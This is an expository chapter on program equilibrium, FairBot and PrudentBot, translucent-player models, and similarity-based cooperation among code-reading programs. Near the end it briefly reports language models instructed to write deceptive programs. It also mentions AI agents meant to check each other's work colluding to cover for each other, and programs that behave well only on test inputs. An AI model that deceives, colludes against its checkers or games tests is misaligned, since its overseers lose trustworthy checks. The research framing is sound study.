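Tennenholtz published this result in 2004, but others had found it earlier. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard who stacked games in levels) and its further formalization to Tennenholtz. R. Preston McAfee had described the same program in 1984. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, recalls that researchers reinvented the setting about three times and that all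 the early papers contain this program.

The rule "if the texts match, give; otherwise keep" has a weakness, which is that it compares the programs' texts and not what the programs do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the same payoffs as the cap example and imagines adding to one of the two programs a comment, which is a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. The texts then no longer match, so both programs keep and their owners get 1 each. An extra space would have the same effect, as would reordering the rule as "if the texts differ, keep; otherwise give".

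Bill and Rose can avoid this if they agree on a text beforehand. The program works badly among strangers. If ten versions are equally common, each meets a copy of itself one time in ten and averages a payoff of 1.1 instead of 2. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to know them all in advance.

### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

A better program would work out what the other one will do. It can't just run the other program, because two programs that run each other never finish. Danielson broke this loop with a stand-in. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. Its "FairBot" searches for a proof that the other program will give to it. It gives if it finds one and keeps otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never gives to a program that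 keeps against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. This is harder to see, because each FairBot gives only if it can prove that the other will, and neither seems able to go first. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a survey of about 100 computer science students and faculty, of whom around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

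By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P itself. This is surprising because proofs are supposed to establish truths, so one might expect the statement to be provable for any P, even an open conjecture. Let P be "both programs will give". Anyone who reads the code of two FairBots can verify that if there is a proof of P, the programs will find it and give, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of P, so the programs find it and both give.

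The proof of the theorem explains how the programs escape the loop. For Bill's and Rose's FairBots, it goes roughly as follows.

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if there is a proof of S, both programs will give". Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. One can check that proof, and so prove that S has one. Combined with S, this yields a proof that both programs will give.
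3. If there is a proof that both will give, the programs find it, and both do give.
4. So if there is a proof of S, both programs give. But this is exactly what S means, so the first three steps amount to a proof of S.
5. Since S now has a proof, both programs give.

The argument never has to trace how Bill's program models Rose's program modeling Bill's. It is circular in a harmless way, like a prediction that comes true because people believe it.

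The same theorem works against programs that look more trusting. Critch and colleagues describe one that gives unless it finds a proof that the other will keep. It never exploits anyone, since it keeps only from programs that also keep. But when two of them meet, a proof that both will keep would make both keep. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both keep and get 1 each, while two FairBots, which are more suspicious, get 2 each.

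Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. Whatever Bill submits, Rose's FairBot gives only if it can prove that his program gives. Bill therefore gets 2 if his program provably gives and at most 1 if it doesn't. The two programs don't need to have the same source code, and they may be in different programming languages or even use somewhat different proof systems.

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a fixed number of characters. Two FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough, but both keep if it is too low for any useful proof. Critch and colleagues note that ten characters are too few to prove even that an unconditional defector will keep, while a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, are more than enough.

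Searching for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Programs that tried the standard proof of cooperation first could finish in a fraction of a second, but that proof has to be adapted to the details of both programs. Critch and colleagues expected that an ordinary computer could run a practical version, though in 2022 they still listed this as an open problem. Any search may also fail on some programs. For example, if Rose submits a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

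### Cooperating on the basis of a simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it gives without reading the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own text as the input, and does whatever that program does.

If both players submit this program, Bill's may run Rose's, which may run Bill's, and so on. But each program has a 5% chance of giving outright, which ends the chain. The average chain is 20 programs long, and fewer than 1% are longer than 100. The last program gives, so the one that ran it gives too, as does every earlier program in the chain, and both players always get 2.

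Call the small probability e, and suppose Bill tries to do better with a program that always keeps. Rose's program gives with probability e, so Bill expects 3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e. With e = 0.05, this is 1.10, which is less than 2. Keeping only some of the time doesn't help him, because Rose's program copies his and each cap it withholds lowers his payoff by 2. With the cap payoffs, the two programs are in equilibrium as long as e is at most one half.

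Unlike FairBot, this program can lose slightly to a defector, getting 0.95 instead of 1. It also works against programs too complicated to prove anything about, if it can run them. Oesterheld compares it to Tit for Tat, with simulations inside a single game taking the place of earlier rounds.

With three players, this method may never finish, because each program has to run two others, each of which may run two more. With e = 0.05, every program starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations can keep multiplying. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how many levels of simulation remain, so every branch ends. The paper also proves that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot produce every equilibrium that text comparison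 can.

### Comparison with Gauthier's and Danielson's players

Barasz and colleagues also constructed "PrudentBot", because FairBot gives to unconditional cooperators even though it could take a cap from them without giving one. Before it gives, PrudentBot requires a proof that the other program will give to it and a proof that the other program would keep its cap when facing an unconditional defector. For the second proof, PrudentBot has to assume that its basic proof system is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including the false one that a defector will give. Without this assumption, PrudentBot could not rule out that FairBot would find such a proof and give to a defector.

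The table shows what each program gets with the cap payoffs. The simulating program gives outright 5% of the time.

| Program | Exact copy | Same rule, different text | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matcher | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulating program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

The copy-matcher follows the same rule as Danielson's program that cooperates only with copies of itself. It has little in common with Gauthier's constrained maximizer, because it defects against any program whose code differs from its own, even one that would cooperate.

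FairBot is much closer to the constrained maximizer and to Danielson's conditional cooperator, because it gives to those who will give in return. With the caps, though, Gauthier's agent gives whenever it thinks the other player is more likely than not to give, whereas FairBot gives only if it can prove that the other player will. Requiring a proof makes q, the chance of trusting a defector in Gauthier's formula, exactly 0. Constraint is then the better disposition however rare it is, as long as the few FairBots in a population sometimes meet and can prove that they will give to each other.

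FairBot treats anyone it can't read as a defector. If Bill's program would give but its code is too tangled for Rose's FairBot to prove this within the limit, FairBot keeps. Critch and colleagues consider this attractive because it rewards people for writing code that others can check. Gauthier's constrained maximizers also benefit from being easy to read, but he did not make readability a condition of fair treatment.

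PrudentBot corresponds to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which can apply a similar test by running its opponent against a stand-in that always keeps. Both tests are only approximate. For example, if a program gives to everyone except unconditional defectors, PrudentBot gives to it and gets 2, although it could have kept and got 3.

Gauthier's "moral monster" objection also applies to PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of someone who has a cold and would rather stay at home than go out and infect his friends. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put him in hospital, and he could cooperate in return by going out and spreading it, but nobody thinks he is obliged to. The example shows that exploiting an unconditional cooperator is sometimes harmless, but Gauthier was worried about exploiting people. Barasz and colleagues themselves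 point out that if we cared about viruses as we do about friends, the payoffs would no longer be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The simulating program is also a conditional cooperator, but it accepts a small fixed risk of being exploited. It always cooperates with its copies (p = 1) and cooperates with unconditional defectors 5% of the time (q = 0.05). By Gauthier's condition, it therefore does better than the defectors once it makes up more than 1/19 of the population, or about 5%. Danielson didn't count Tit for Tat as moral because it gains in later rounds. That reason doesn't apply here, because the simulated rounds have no payoffs.

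*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that prove things about their opponents mostly cooperate with programs that simulate them, despite these differences. FairBot can prove from the simulating program's code that if FairBot cooperates, the other program will too. Löb's theorem then applies much as it does between two FairBots, and both programs cooperate. The copy-matcher cooperates with none of the others.

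PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the simulating program sometimes gives even to a defector. In Oesterheld's version, PrudentBot requires a proof only that the other program would keep from a defector with at least a certain probability. If it requires 95%, it cooperates with the simulating program in the table. If it requires 99%, it keeps, and the simulating program gives only 5% of the time. PrudentBot then gets 1.10 and the other 0.95, although both were designed to cooperate and could have had 2 each. Barasz and colleagues also show that any program that decides by this kind of proof and keeps from defectors, as FairBot and PrudentBot do, will fail to cooperate with some variants of FairBot that rely on stronger assumptions about consistency.

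### Too many equilibria and too few predictions

None of these programs includes Gauthier's requirement that a bargain be fair, and program equilibrium doesn't add one. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. Some program equilibrium yields each pair of average payoffs that the players can achieve by randomizing independently, provided each gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. With the caps, that minimum is 1 for each player.

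A constrained maximizer turned down Rose's proposal that Bill always give while she gives with a probability of 0.6. But Bill and Rose could each submit a program that carries out its part of the proposal if the other program's text is the expected one, and keeps otherwise. Bill would then get 1.2 and Rose 2.4. Bill would get at most 1 with any other program, so even this unequal exchange is an equilibrium.

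Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If Rose submits a program that always keeps, Bill can get no more than 1, so he may as well do the same. Exact detection therefore allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Bill and Rose still have to expect the same equilibrium, which is the difficulty Franssen found in the choice between dispositions.

It can also be hard to tell what two programs will do, even when their full text is available. Suppose FairBot meets the trusting program that gives unless it can prove that the other will keep. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot keeps and the trusting program gives, but they had no proof. They argued that researchers should study such encounters before studying equilibria, because a designer who can't predict what a program will do can't choose the best program.

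No program does best against every opponent. For any program Bill might submit, Rose could write one that gives to every program except his. Barasz and colleagues think such spiteful programs are unlikely to arise naturally, but found no satisfactory way to exclude them and define the best program among the rest.

Mimics can also fool programs that read code badly. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld, had entered a tournament of short programs in which many entrants looked for a line of text that meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld remembers an earlier tournament, from about 2014, in which programs checked each other for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. Although the programs could read each other's complete code, they relied on a sign that a defector could easily copy.

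### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write such programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read strategic programs and write their own.

The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Twelve models had to predict from the code whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. To keep the models from relying on telltale names, the researchers also removed comments and renamed the strategies. In the hardest version, they replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings.

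| Model | Original code | Renamed strategies | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models made more mistakes about strategies that involve chance. Even the best model reads the programs imperfectly, so they are translucent to it although their code is fully visible. For a rough calculation, suppose that it errs equally often about cooperators and defectors, so that p is 0.88 and q is 0.12. The ratio p/q is then 7.3, far higher than for strangers who had talked for half an hour, and by Gauthier's condition constraint would be advantageous once about 16% of the population was constrained. But nobody had written these strategies to fool a reader, and the test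 did not cover how they would treat the model itself.

In the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 played against each other in pairs. Each player wrote a program, and the two programs, which could read each other's code, played ten rounds of a game. The players then saw the results and their opponent's code and wrote new programs. Each run had ten of these cycles, and each pairing had ten runs. The researchers told some players only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

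Players of every type generally earned most against the cooperative ones. The other types exploited cooperative players somewhat, but the losses were moderate, and the deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. According to a second language model that classified the programs, cooperative players mostly wrote defences, and only deceptive players often wrote code meant to mislead.

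Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the initial mix of types.

These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than one might expect from the setting. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and turned into variants of Tit for Tat. Because each game lasted ten rounds, the programs could cooperate through ordinary repeated play and had little need to read each other's code. A test of readable dispositions would have to use one-round games.

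### Which earlier authors these papers cite

FairBot and PrudentBot closely resemble Danielson's conditional and reciprocal cooperators, but there is no evidence of borrowing in the reference lists. Barasz and colleagues do not cite Gauthier, Frank or Danielson. They cite Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz, as well as a 1987 article in which Binmore imagined machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. They attribute their inspiration to philosophical work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice.

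Critch and colleagues cite Tennenholtz, a 2010 paper on commitment by Adam Kalai and others, and Halpern and Pass's work on translucent players, but not Gauthier, Frank or Danielson. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't cite those three either, nor does Oesterheld's 2022 note, which traces the idea to McAfee, Howard, Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. A database entry for *Robust program equilibrium* lists seven cited works. The five with titles include Howard's and Tennenholtz's articles and nothing by Gauthier, Frank or Danielson, but the other two are listed without titles.

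A missing citation doesn't prove that an author never encountered an idea. Binmore is a possible link, since he wrote about machines that read each other and also criticized Gauthier. But according to Barasz and colleagues, his 1987 analysis rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, so he is an unlikely source for programs designed to achieve it.

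## Models of partial transparency

FairBot and similar programs can read every line of the other program, but most agents know much less about each other. Gauthier and Frank described this partial transparency with error rates. In some later models, a player worries that others will notice a change of plan. In others, a program receives a rough signal about the other program instead of its code.

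### Noticing a change of plan

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) begins with two large firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued costs a large penalty, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which suing is defection. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm plans not to sue, but believes that if it changed its mind, the other firm might find out and would then sue too. The firm should stick to its plan if the chance of a leak, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the reward for suing. If the penalty is 20 times the reward, any chance above 5% is enough. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

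The same reasoning applies to Bill. If he expects Rose to give her cap, he gains 1 by keeping his own but loses 2 if she notices and keeps hers. He should give his cap if he thinks she is more than 50% likely to notice. She might notice because he looks guilty or his pupils widen.

Halpern and Pass use the word "translucent", as Gauthier did, but they don't cite him and mean something different by it. In Gauthier's theory, Rose detects Bill's disposition, which he has before they meet. In Halpern and Pass's model, she detects that he is switching from one strategy to another, so if he always intended to keep his cap, she has nothing to notice. The chance of detection in their model is also only Bill's belief, so he will cooperate if he thinks Rose would notice a switch, even if she wouldn't. Gauthier's constrained maximizers benefit only if people really can recognize each other.

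### What rational players can do

Standard game theory assumes that if Bill changes his strategy, Rose's stays the same. Halpern and Pass drop this assumption. For every situation and every switch of strategy a player might make, their model specifies the situation that would result. If Bill's switch leaks, Rose may change her plan, and her change may leak too, so the model specifies only the situation after everyone has stopped adjusting. They considered adding the leaks to the game as extra moves, but then they would have needed a rule for how players react to each leak, and it would have been unclear what it means for a player to intend an act he may still revise.

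A player is rational in this model if he expects at least as much from his strategy as from any other, allowing for how he thinks the others would respond if he switched. Bill can justify giving his cap by believing that Rose will give if he does and keep if he switches. But no belief can justify a strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. Halpern and Pass call such a strategy "minimax dominated". Giving is not minimax dominated, because it can bring Bill 2 and keeping can bring him as little as 1.

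Halpern and Pass's main result concerns players who are rational and expect the same of each other. Bill must believe that Rose would still act rationally if he switched strategies, that she believes the same about him, and so on without end. They prove that such players can use exactly the strategies that survive repeated deletion of all minimax dominated strategies. With the caps there is nothing to delete, so Bill and Rose may each give or keep. If a switch never affects anyone else, only keeping is rational, which is the standard answer.

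Repeated deletion has more effect in other games. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 gives at most 1, while any other number gives at least 1.5, so a rational player never names 1. Once both players have ruled out 1, naming 2 gives at most 2, while any higher number gives at least 2.5. Repeating this argument leaves only 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the theorem shows that translucent players can cooperate rationally but gives no reason to expect that they will.

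Halpern and Pass also compare their model with program equilibrium, which allows more outcomes because a program can carry out a threat that hurts its owner. Suppose Rose could burn down her own house, which would leave her with −10 and Bill with −1, whatever he did. She could submit a program that keeps her cap if the text of Bill's program matches a particular program that always gives, and burns the house otherwise. Bill would then give up his cap for nothing, because 0 is better than −1. This threat doesn't work in Halpern and Pass's model, because burning the house is minimax dominated and Bill believes that Rose would stay rational whatever he did. Mutual cooperation doesn't depend on such threats, since Rose can punish Bill just by keeping her cap.

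### How likely detection has to be

The theorem places no limit on how strongly Bill may believe that Rose would notice. Halpern and Pass left the case where detection is unlikely for later work. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) assign a probability to detection and work out when cooperation is rational.

Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Bill intends to cooperate. He thinks that Rose will cooperate with probability β, and that if he switches to defecting, she will notice with probability α and defect too.

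1. If Bill cooperates, he pays c and receives b with probability β, so he expects βb − c.
2. If he switches, he pays nothing. Rose now cooperates only if she was going to and fails to notice, so he expects (1 − α)βb.
3. Cooperating is at least as good if βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to αβb ≥ c.

Bill saves c for certain by switching, but he loses b if Rose was going to cooperate and notices the switch, which has probability αβ. If α is zero, he loses nothing by switching, which is the usual argument for defection.

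With the caps, b is 2 and c is 1, so the condition is that αβ is at least one half. (Both players also start with a cap worth 1 to them, but this adds the same amount to both sides.)

### Comparison with Gauthier's condition

The table below compares this condition with Gauthier's for the caps, using new calculations from the two formulas. Capraro and Halpern do not make this comparison. In Gauthier's case, the chance of detection is 1 − q, the chance that a constrained maximizer recognizes a straightforward one. The value of p is 1, on the assumption that constrained maximizers always recognize each other.

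| Share who cooperate (β or r) | Detection needed, Capraro and Halpern | Detection needed, Gauthier |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 56% | 53% |
| 75% | 67% | 57% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 25% | Impossible | 80% |

The two conditions agree if everyone cooperates but differ when some agents defect, because Gauthier's agent can refuse to deal with defectors. Suppose half the population cooperates and the chance of detection is two thirds. Capraro and Halpern's cooperator gives to everyone, so he gets 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. He could expect 1.33 by defecting. A constrained maximizer also gets 2 from each cooperator, but he keeps his cap when he recognizes a defector, which happens in two thirds of his meetings with them. His average is 1.33, the same as a straightforward maximizer's.

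The two theories also differ in what happens to habitual defectors. In the equilibria that Capraro and Halpern construct, a player who intended to defect all along reveals nothing and meets as much cooperation as anyone else. If 75% of people cooperate, the cooperators average 1.5 in cap payoffs and the habitual defectors 2.5. The model can therefore explain why someone who already means to cooperate doesn't change his mind, but not how he came to have that intention or why cooperators would survive in competition with habitual defectors. Gauthier's theory addresses the question of survival, because others may detect a straightforward maximizer's disposition even if he never wavers.

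### The fit with experiments

Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where players cannot see each other's faces. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often notice a change of mind, though these beliefs are arguably out of place in a laboratory. The condition depends only on what the player believes, so a mistaken belief can satisfy it as well as a correct one.

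They tested the model against patterns that experimenters had already found in four games.

| Game | People cooperate more when |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation brings a larger benefit or costs less |
| Public goods game | Each contribution is worth more to everyone, or the group is larger |
| Traveler's Dilemma | The reward for undercutting the other player is smaller |
| Price competition | The minimum price is lower, or there are fewer firms |

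The Prisoner's Dilemma pattern follows from αβb ≥ c. In the public goods game, the neighbours can each pay 1 towards a project, and each payment is worth 0.5 to every one of them. If one of three neighbours decides not to pay, he saves 0.5 on balance, but each of the other two may notice and withhold a payment too. Paying is rational for him if αβ is at least one half. With ten neighbours, nine others might notice, so αβ need only be at least one ninth.

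In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage, and each claims an amount, say between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the airline adds a bonus for whoever made it and deducts the same amount from the other. If they claim the same, both simply receive that amount. Cooperating means claiming 100. A traveler who expects the other to claim 100 is tempted to claim 99, but risks that the other will notice and claim only 2. With a bonus of 20, claiming 100 is rational if the chance of detection is at least about 14%. With a bonus of 50, it has to be about 25%. (These figures come from the paper's expected payoffs. Its final formula for low chances of detection contains an algebraic slip, which doesn't affect the direction of the prediction.)

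The model does less well on price competition. Each firm names a price, the firm with the lowest price makes the only sale, and firms that tie for lowest share it. Cooperating means charging the maximum, say 100. Capraro and Halpern assume in their proof that a firm can't do better by charging 99, which is true only if detection is likely enough. With two firms, cooperation brings 50 and undercutting brings 99 if the rival doesn't notice, so the chance of detection must be at least about 50%. With three firms, the chance that each rival notices need only be about 42%, because either might notice. A firm that puts the chance at 45% would therefore undercut one rival but not two, whereas in experiments cooperation falls as the number of firms rises. The model does predict that cooperation breaks down in large groups, because a firm sells nothing at 100 unless all the others also charge 100.

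It also offers an explanation for an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 90% of players defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. Once a player knows the other's choice, changing their own mind can no longer affect it, so α is zero.

Most of the rival theories that Capraro and Halpern consider fail to account for some of the patterns. In one of them, people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This implies that people never cooperate more than half the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet nearly 80% cooperated in an experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost. But Capraro and Halpern say the patterns also fit a theory by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, which doesn't involve detection. In that theory, people care about total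 welfare and about whoever ends up worst off.

To tell the two theories apart, Capraro and Halpern used a game in which one person either takes a sum of money from a stranger or gives the stranger the same sum. About a quarter of people gave the money away, which Charness and Rabin's theory doesn't predict. The translucency model can allow for this if people think their friends might find out and would approve. But this version is about reputation. The stranger has no choice to make, so it doesn't matter whether he can tell what the other person is about to do.

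Capraro and Halpern recommend measuring α, which would give more direct evidence, but they did not do so themselves. In 2014 they cited experiments in which pictures of watching eyes led people to litter less or contribute more to a shared fund, and suggested that the eyes made people feel more translucent. But a picture of eyes might remind people of a social norm without making them think that anyone could tell what they were planning.

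The model also requires cooperators to be optimistic about others. In the cap game, αβ must be at least one half, so a cooperator must expect at least half of the other players to cooperate, even if he is certain that they would notice a switch. In the Amsterdam experiment, only 21% of the people who chose before meeting their partners cooperated. The model can explain why these people cooperated only if they greatly overestimated how many others would.

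### A signal of similarity

Other models give programs partial information about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, from *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). Each program receives a single number that measures how similar the two programs are, but none of the other's code. It uses this number to set its probability of cooperating.

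An example with the caps, which is not from either paper, shows how one number can be enough. Bill and Rose each submit a limit. Each program then receives a reading, which is the gap between the two limits plus a random error between 0 and 1. The program gives if the reading is no higher than its own limit. If both limits are 1, the gap is 0, so no reading is above 1 and both programs always give.

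Suppose Bill lowers his limit to 0.9 so that he can sometimes keep his cap. The gap is now 0.1. His program gives 80% of the time, and Rose's gives 90% of the time because her readings have risen too. He saves 0.2 by giving less often and loses 0.2 because Rose also gives less often, so he still gets 2. He would get less than 2 if he lowered his limit below 0.5 or raised it above 1. Neither player can therefore do better than to submit 1. But if the readings registered only half the gap, Bill would get 2.05 with a limit of 0.9, and submitting 1 would no longer be an equilibrium. The signal must be sensitive enough that Rose's cooperation falls at least half as fast as Bill's, which matches the detection chance of one half that Capraro and Halpern's condition requires if everyone else cooperates.

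In this example, Bill can't defect more often without changing the reading. If he could submit a program that always kept but still registered as identical to Rose's, he would get 3.

### Changes that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about such disguises. In their model, a program receives a belief about the other program, in the form of a list of possible programs with a probability for each. The belief depends on which program the other player submitted. At one extreme, the list contains only the right program, which gives the same result as reading its code. At the other, the list is the same whatever the other player submits, so it reveals nothing.

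A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program he submits, any belief it receives and any act, he could instead submit a program that takes that act and looks exactly the same to the other player. If both players have undetectable deviations, every equilibrium in which each submits a single program produces a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

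To prove this, suppose Bill and Rose both gave their caps in some equilibrium. Bill could replace his program with one that looks the same to Rose's program but keeps his cap. Her program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still give her cap, and he would get 3 instead of 2. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium.

A signal can thus carry a lot of information and still be useless for cooperation. Rose might learn the length of Bill's program, its programming language and the name of the company that wrote it. If Bill can find a cooperating and a defecting program that match on all of these, nothing she has learned can deter him from defecting. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program from the outside. If Rose sees only how Bill's program behaves on certain test inputs, it can cooperate on those and defect on all others. Testing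 can deter him only if his program can't distinguish the real exchange from a test.

This is a general form of the problem of mimics. Frank hoped that guilt would show on the face in a way that people without guilt could not fake. In the terms of the theorem, he needed at least some deviations to be detectable. Full access to the code guarantees this, because any difference between two programs is visible in their code.

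The theorem doesn't establish how much information is enough once deviations are partly detectable. More information lets a program catch more kinds of defection, but it also changes the program's input and may therefore change its behavior. Duclaux and colleagues used a computer experiment to study whether cooperation grows steadily with transparency, but they did not prove that it does.

### Eight programs with blurred information

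They used eight programs. The names FairBot and "trusting program" come from the previous section, and the guardian follows the same rule as the guardians added to Danielson's players.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always give |
| Unconditional defector | Always keep |
| FairBot | Give if there is a short enough proof that the other will give |
| Trusting program | Give unless there is a short enough proof that the other will keep |
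| Guardian | Do what the other does to an unconditional cooperator |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the other does to an unconditional defector |
| OBot | Give only if the other gives to both unconditional programs |
| EBot | Keep from anyone who gives to an unconditional defector; otherwise give if the other gives to an unconditional cooperator or to a program that copies its opponent |

The payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1, as with the caps, but raises the other player's by 3 instead of 2, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

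Before running the experiment, Duclaux and colleagues had to work out what each program does against every other. This settled, at least for a specific proof system, the open question of what happens when FairBot meets the trusting program. Swapping "give" and "keep" throughout FairBot's code turns it into the trusting program. Because the proof system treats the two acts alike, the same swap turns any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. FairBot never gives to a program that keeps, so FairBot keeps and the trusting program gives, as Critch and colleagues had conjectured. A proof checker confirmed this and the other results.

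With full transparency, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which everyone cooperates. The researchers generated 1,000 random starting populations and let the more successful programs become more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, 955 of them as a mixture of FairBots, guardians and unconditional cooperators. These three always cooperate with each other, so none has an advantage. But FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where it makes up at least one ninth of the population. It does not cooperate with programs that exploit the other two.

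The researchers blurred the information by making each program hard to tell apart from similar ones. In one set of simulations, which used what they call behavioral signals, programs counted as similar if they acted alike against most of the eight. In the other set, which used syntactic signals, programs counted as similar if their code was similar. The researchers measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among six, and 0.48 leaves about as much as a choice among three.

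Each program also had a caution level. It worked out which programs on its list it would cooperate with, and cooperated if their probabilities added up to at least that level. Suppose Rose's FairBot assigns a 70% probability to facing another FairBot and 30% to facing an unconditional defector. It gives if its caution level is 0.6 and keeps if it is 0.8. Unlike the original FairBot, this version can lose to a defector that resembles a cooperator.

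The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. The researchers tested levels 0.01 apart.

| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioral signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioral signals. There they cycled endlessly among four programs, and both players cooperated in about 20% of encounters.

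Part of this abruptness comes from the design. Opponents always form the same belief about a given program, and a program changes its act only when the total probability crosses its caution level. In Gauthier's model, people misjudge some individuals and not others, so a small improvement in recognition brings a small improvement in payoffs. The design also explains the last row of the table. Unless transparency is complete, the signals never rule out any program, including the unconditional defector, so a program that requires certainty does not give.

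Syntactic signals supported cooperation at lower transparency than behavioral signals when programs were less cautious, but the reverse was true at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9. The amount of information in a signal is thus only part of what matters, because two signals can remove the same amount of uncertainty and still confuse different pairs of programs. Confusing a FairBot with a guardian does less harm than confusing it with a defector.

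Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AI agents as possible collusion, for example when agents supposed to check each other's work instead cover for each other.

### The choice of programs and an unsolved problem in logic

As in Danielson's tournaments, the results depend on which programs take part. Duclaux and colleagues tried three other sets of programs, but only with full transparency. In two of them, every population again reached full cooperation, and in the third, 97.5% did. That third set included a program that defects on FairBot and cooperates with every other program, even unconditional defectors. Defectors gain from meeting it and FairBots lose, so FairBots have trouble spreading once they are rare. Nobody has tested whether the thresholds in the table would be similar with other sets of programs or with the cap payoffs.

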